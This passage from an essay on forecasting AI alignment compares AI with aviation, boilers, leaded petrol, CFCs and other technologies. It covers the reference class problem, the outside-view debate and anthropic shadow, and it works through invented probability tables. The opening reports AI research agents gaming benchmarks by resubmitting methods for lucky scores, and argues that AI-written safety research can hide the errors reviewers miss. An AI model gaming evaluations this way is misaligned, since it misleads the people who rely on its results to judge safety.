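People still have to check the results. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of runs, sometimes by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Their benchmarks made the honest results fairly easy to judge, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would stay loyal once it could take over.

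Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that research by AI agents could mislead people even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. If agents write ten papers concluding that the next model is safe, but all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in AI safety, people might release a dangerous model first.

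Barak also doubts that there will be a period when AI can do expert research but companies have not yet deployed it in risky settings. He would rather devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety from now on than save the effort for later. More computing power would produce results faster, but people may not be able to check them as quickly. For example, people took much longer to check Mythos Preview's attack on AES than the model took to find it.

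## Turning precedents into an estimate

Decker and Barak both compare AI with aviation, but Decker expects alignment to keep up and Barak doesn't. They disagree more about what aviation's history implies for AI than about the history itself. Turning such comparisons into a probability requires deciding which technologies to include, how much weight to give each one, and what counts as success.

### One plane in three classes

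Suppose an insurer in 2017 wanted to estimate how often airlines would lose the new Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines lost the previous version of the 737 about 0.16 times per million flights. The rate is about 0.7 for all earlier 737s together and about 1.6 for all the large jets in Boeing's 2004 summary. The insurer would have had some reason to use each rate, because the MAX was a large jet, a 737 and the successor to the previous version, but the highest rate was ten times the lowest. Some of these figures include years after 2017, but the insurer would have faced the same choice.

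Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever people can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on which they choose (Hájek 2007). In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions. Philosophers had mostly treated it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency.

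Hájek's solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. On this view, the MAX has one chance of crashing given that it is a 737, another given that it is a large jet, and so on, but no single unconditional chance. That removes the question of which one is true, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't tell the insurer which probability to use.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the MAX, that class is the previous version, whose loss rate has turned out fairly close to the MAX's. The advice is much less useful for superintelligence. The narrowest class, earlier superintelligences, has no members, while a class as broad as "powerful technologies" mixes X-ray machines with nuclear bombs. Some classes also overlap without one being narrower than the other. AI is both software and a technology that could kill a great many people,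 and those two classes have very different safety records.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem gets easier when someone has many predictions to make. If two doctors assign different risks to thousands of patients, a hospital can check how many of the patients they disagree about fall ill. But this doesn't reveal any individual patient's risk, and the first superintelligence would also be a single case.

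### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they rely on a reference class instead of the details of a case. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued about applying this to AI for more than twenty years. In an email titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that the outside view works only with data that come close to repeated, independent draws from the same process. He said that analogies don't meet that standard and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

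In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky gave an example where the method works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before. Past essays are a good guide here because the same student is writing a similar essay under similar pressure.

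People disagreed about which past cases to compare AI to. Hanson used a series of jumps in growth. The human population doubled every 230,000 years in the age of hunting and every 860 years after farming began, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Another forum member compared the idea of an AI-driven transformation to prophecies of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's example with one of its own. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions.

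Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single extrapolation. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a scale, and thinks the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well others had done using concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The request is reasonable, because a causal argument can go wrong as easily as an analogy if nobody has made successful predictions with its concepts.

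By 2021 Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists eight things people call an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other uses benefit from the good reputation of reference classes, though the evidence for that reputation comes from forecasts based on real statistics. He would rather people said exactly which method they were using. He describes analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the cases only loosely similar.

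Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One wrote that people also misuse the word "truth" without anyone proposing to drop it. Another still finds it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. He stood by his advice. By his definitions, nearly everyone who compares AI to aircraft or reactors is using an analogy. The comparison may still be a good one, but the track record of reference class forecasting isn't evidence for it.

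Skilled forecasters have had trouble with AI too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks, including experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The AI questions were about capabilities, so the results don't show who would forecast alignment best. They do suggest that a good general record doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI, and anyone who underestimates how fast capabilities will improve will also overestimate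 the time left for safety work.

### Which technologies get onto the list

A forecaster who studies only aircraft, lifts and vaccines has a biased sample, because all three became safe. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* argues that LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen make this mistake. They point to earlier technologies that people feared too much and conclude that fears about AI are probably exaggerated too. The same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion if the example were airships, which airlines abandoned after a series of disasters.

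People also select cases because they ended in harm. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and finds historical parallels for them, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Its stated aim is to show that fears about superintelligence match patterns of harm that have already occurred. It does that fairly well, but you can't estimate how often such harm occurs from a list that includes only cases where it did.

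Another selection effect would remain even if a historian listed every technology ever invented, because nobody could record a technology that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that records therefore make such catastrophes look rarer than they are. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not the AI company.) Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods and life survives only one eruption in ten. Among worlds where life has survived, eruptions appear in only about one period in 11, so the survivors' record would understate their frequency by a factor of 5.5.

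The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates. They don't know the rate of eruptions in advance, and a world with frequent deadly eruptions would probably have no survivors. Their own existence is therefore evidence that the rate is low. Suppose they find one eruption in 11 periods. If the true chance per period is *p*, and life survives an eruption with probability *q*, the probability of that record is proportional to

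q × p × (1 − p)¹⁰

This is about 72 times larger for *p* = 1/11 than for *p* = 1/2. Because *q* multiplies both figures equally, the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect the comparison. Survivors can estimate the rate from their record much as they would estimate a coin's bias.

Thomas contrasts this with ordinary survivorship bias. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from finding that none has died of a heart attack. If the same ten people had been picked at random when they were young, their long lives would be good evidence for the diet. Lists of safe technologies usually resemble the centenarians, because people choose the examples after seeing how they turned out.

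Thomas's argument seems right to me for a fixed rate of natural disasters, but it is only slightly reassuring about AI, because few past technologies could have killed everyone. If there had been three, each with a 63 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all. Surviving three such technologies can therefore rule out only very high risks per technology.

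### Five cases people leave out

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) discusses technologies that optimists seldom mention, including asbestos products, leaded petrol and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans). The inventors of all three meant to help people. Critics had little success because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute.

The delays for leaded petrol and asbestos were longer than any of the four in the table of hazards. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Workers making the lead additive died of poisoning the following year, and public health experts warned about the exhaust fumes. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999, and some countries still use it.

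Steam boilers are a more encouraging case because they eventually became very safe, in much the same way as aircraft. By 1848, explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people, and a weak law passed in 1838 had not stopped the explosions. Congress required proper inspections and pressure tests in 1852, and engineers published a national boiler code in 1915.

Scientists identified the danger of CFCs before the worst damage occurred. In 1974 two chemists calculated that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later. This is perhaps the best precedent for addressing a global danger in time, but it also involved luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with the two chemists, pointed out that industry could have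 developed similar compounds with bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, so the damage might have been catastrophic in the 1970s, before anyone understood it.

In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Nielsen writes that fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and that the number of deaths is disputed. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation instead.

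Adding these five cases doesn't make eventual safety look unlikely. Boilers became safe, leaded petrol left the roads, most countries gave up CFCs, and the main nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in the open air. Asbestos is the clearest exception. Safety before serious harm looks much less likely, because in four of the cases people died before the remedy arrived, and in the fifth, CFCs had already done some lasting damage to the ozone layer. The longer list is still biased, because historians write about disasters and may leave no record of a hazard that engineers removed at the design stage.

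### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment might go like aviation, cars, nuclear power or computer security. The forecaster gives each pattern a weight for how likely AI is to follow it, and a chance of ending in adequate safety if it does. The numbers here are made up to show how the calculation works.

| Pattern | Chance of adequate safety | Weight, first mix | Weight, second mix |
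| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation-like | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Car-like | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear-like | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Security-like | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the first mix, the overall chance is

(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.52

The second mix moves weight from aviation to computer security, and the same sum gives 0.36. The two forecasters could argue at length about the 0.16 difference.

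Now suppose they notice that the 0.9 describes eventual safety, and ask about safety in time instead. Because of aviation's early crashes, they lower its chance to 0.2. The first mix falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.31

The second forecaster's estimate falls to 0.29, so the two now almost agree. Changing the question moved the first forecaster's estimate by 0.21, which is more than the gap created by their different weights. The choice of question can matter as much as the choice of precedent. A consistent forecaster would probably also lower the figures for cars and nuclear power, because safety in those fields came after deaths too.

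The estimate also depends on how the classes are averaged. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) combines several classes to estimate the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years. One class is new and more capable species, judged partly by how many large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff gave some classes less weight by intuition and took a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies figures together instead of adding them. A single zero would make the mean zero, so the method replaces any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value.

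In the invented example, a geometric mean of the original chances of safety for the first mix is 0.38. But if the forecaster averages the chances of *inadequate* safety in the same way and subtracts the result from one, the chance of safety comes out at 0.65. Nothing about AI or history has changed between the two calculations. (Averaging the odds geometrically avoids this inconsistency, and here gives 0.52 again.)

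The four patterns might also leave out what happens with AI. If the forecaster reserves a fifth of the weight for "none of these" and scales down the rest, the first mix gives between 0.42 and 0.62, as the unknown pattern's chance of success goes from 0 to 1. That range still depends on AI following one pattern at a time. AI could give investigators as much evidence as aviation does and still face an intelligent adversary, as computer security does. If safety then required both learning from the evidence and withstanding the adversary, with independent chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the overall chance would be 0.09, whereas an equally weighted average would give 0.5.

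### Forecasting from features

That problem is a reason to compare particular features of technologies rather than whole technologies. Nielsen does this for safety that companies provide because it is profitable. He thinks the market provides safety well when failures harm customers quickly and customers can see the cause, as in aviation, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with cigarettes and air pollution.

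This rule explains some of the omitted cases well. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, and nobody who bought an aerosol spray suffered noticeably from its effect on the ozone layer. The rule does worse on boilers and seat belts. Steamboat explosions killed passengers at once and in public, yet proper inspections came only with a federal law. Drivers who went without seat belts bore the risk themselves, but many still didn't want them. Quick and visible harm seems to help, but customers also have to be able to judge the product and care enough about a small risk.

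For AI, the rule separates problems that people often discuss together. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages soon after its release in 2016, and Nielsen thinks the embarrassment encouraged other companies to develop better training methods. Customers would have no such reason to complain about a hidden aim that became apparent only years later. A forecaster could therefore reasonably be optimistic about rude chatbots and pessimistic about hidden aims, and it would be awkward to express both views as a single weight on aviation.

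Nielsen also doubts that making AI systems obey is the right target. He compares it to making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. If he is right, a forecaster certain that alignment will succeed would still have to estimate the danger from people using obedient AI to make weapons.

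*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* instead compares the amount of work, measured in person-years. It judges alignment harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on track to finish in time. If that much had taken ten years, the rest would take another 40 to 90 at the same pace, although funding and help from AI are both growing. People can count person-years, but the percentage is little more than an impression. Apollo's engineers knew what a successful landing would look like, whereas alignment researchers can't yet say how much work remains.

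The same comparison can also support different forecasts. Dickens, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that even this modest level of difficulty would probably be fatal. A reader replied that extinction would be a real possibility if something like an all-powerful foreign civilisation suddenly appeared, but that technology has historically developed gradually and under the influence of human values. They disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, which a count of person-years doesn't measure.

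Breaking the comparison into features makes such disagreements easier to find. It also lets a forecaster use evidence from AI itself. For example, if monitors become worse at catching misbehaviour, the forecaster can lower the estimate for that feature without deciding whether AI as a whole has become less like aviation.

Sorting the precedents by their features leaves even less data for each estimate. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether failures leave evidence and whether an adversary is involved, can combine in 32 ways. Aviation, cars, nuclear power, computer security and the five omitted cases make nine examples, so at least 23 of the combinations have no example. A sixth feature would double the number of combinations to 64.

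Forecasters choose features with hindsight, much as they choose precedents. Someone who already expects disaster will notice that AI can act as an adversary, while someone who doesn't will notice how quickly companies can update it. Forecasters can partly guard against this by writing down the features and what each should predict before looking at a new case. Nielsen's rule would have done well on leaded petrol and badly on seat belts, so a forecaster who had tested it on both would trust it less on AI.
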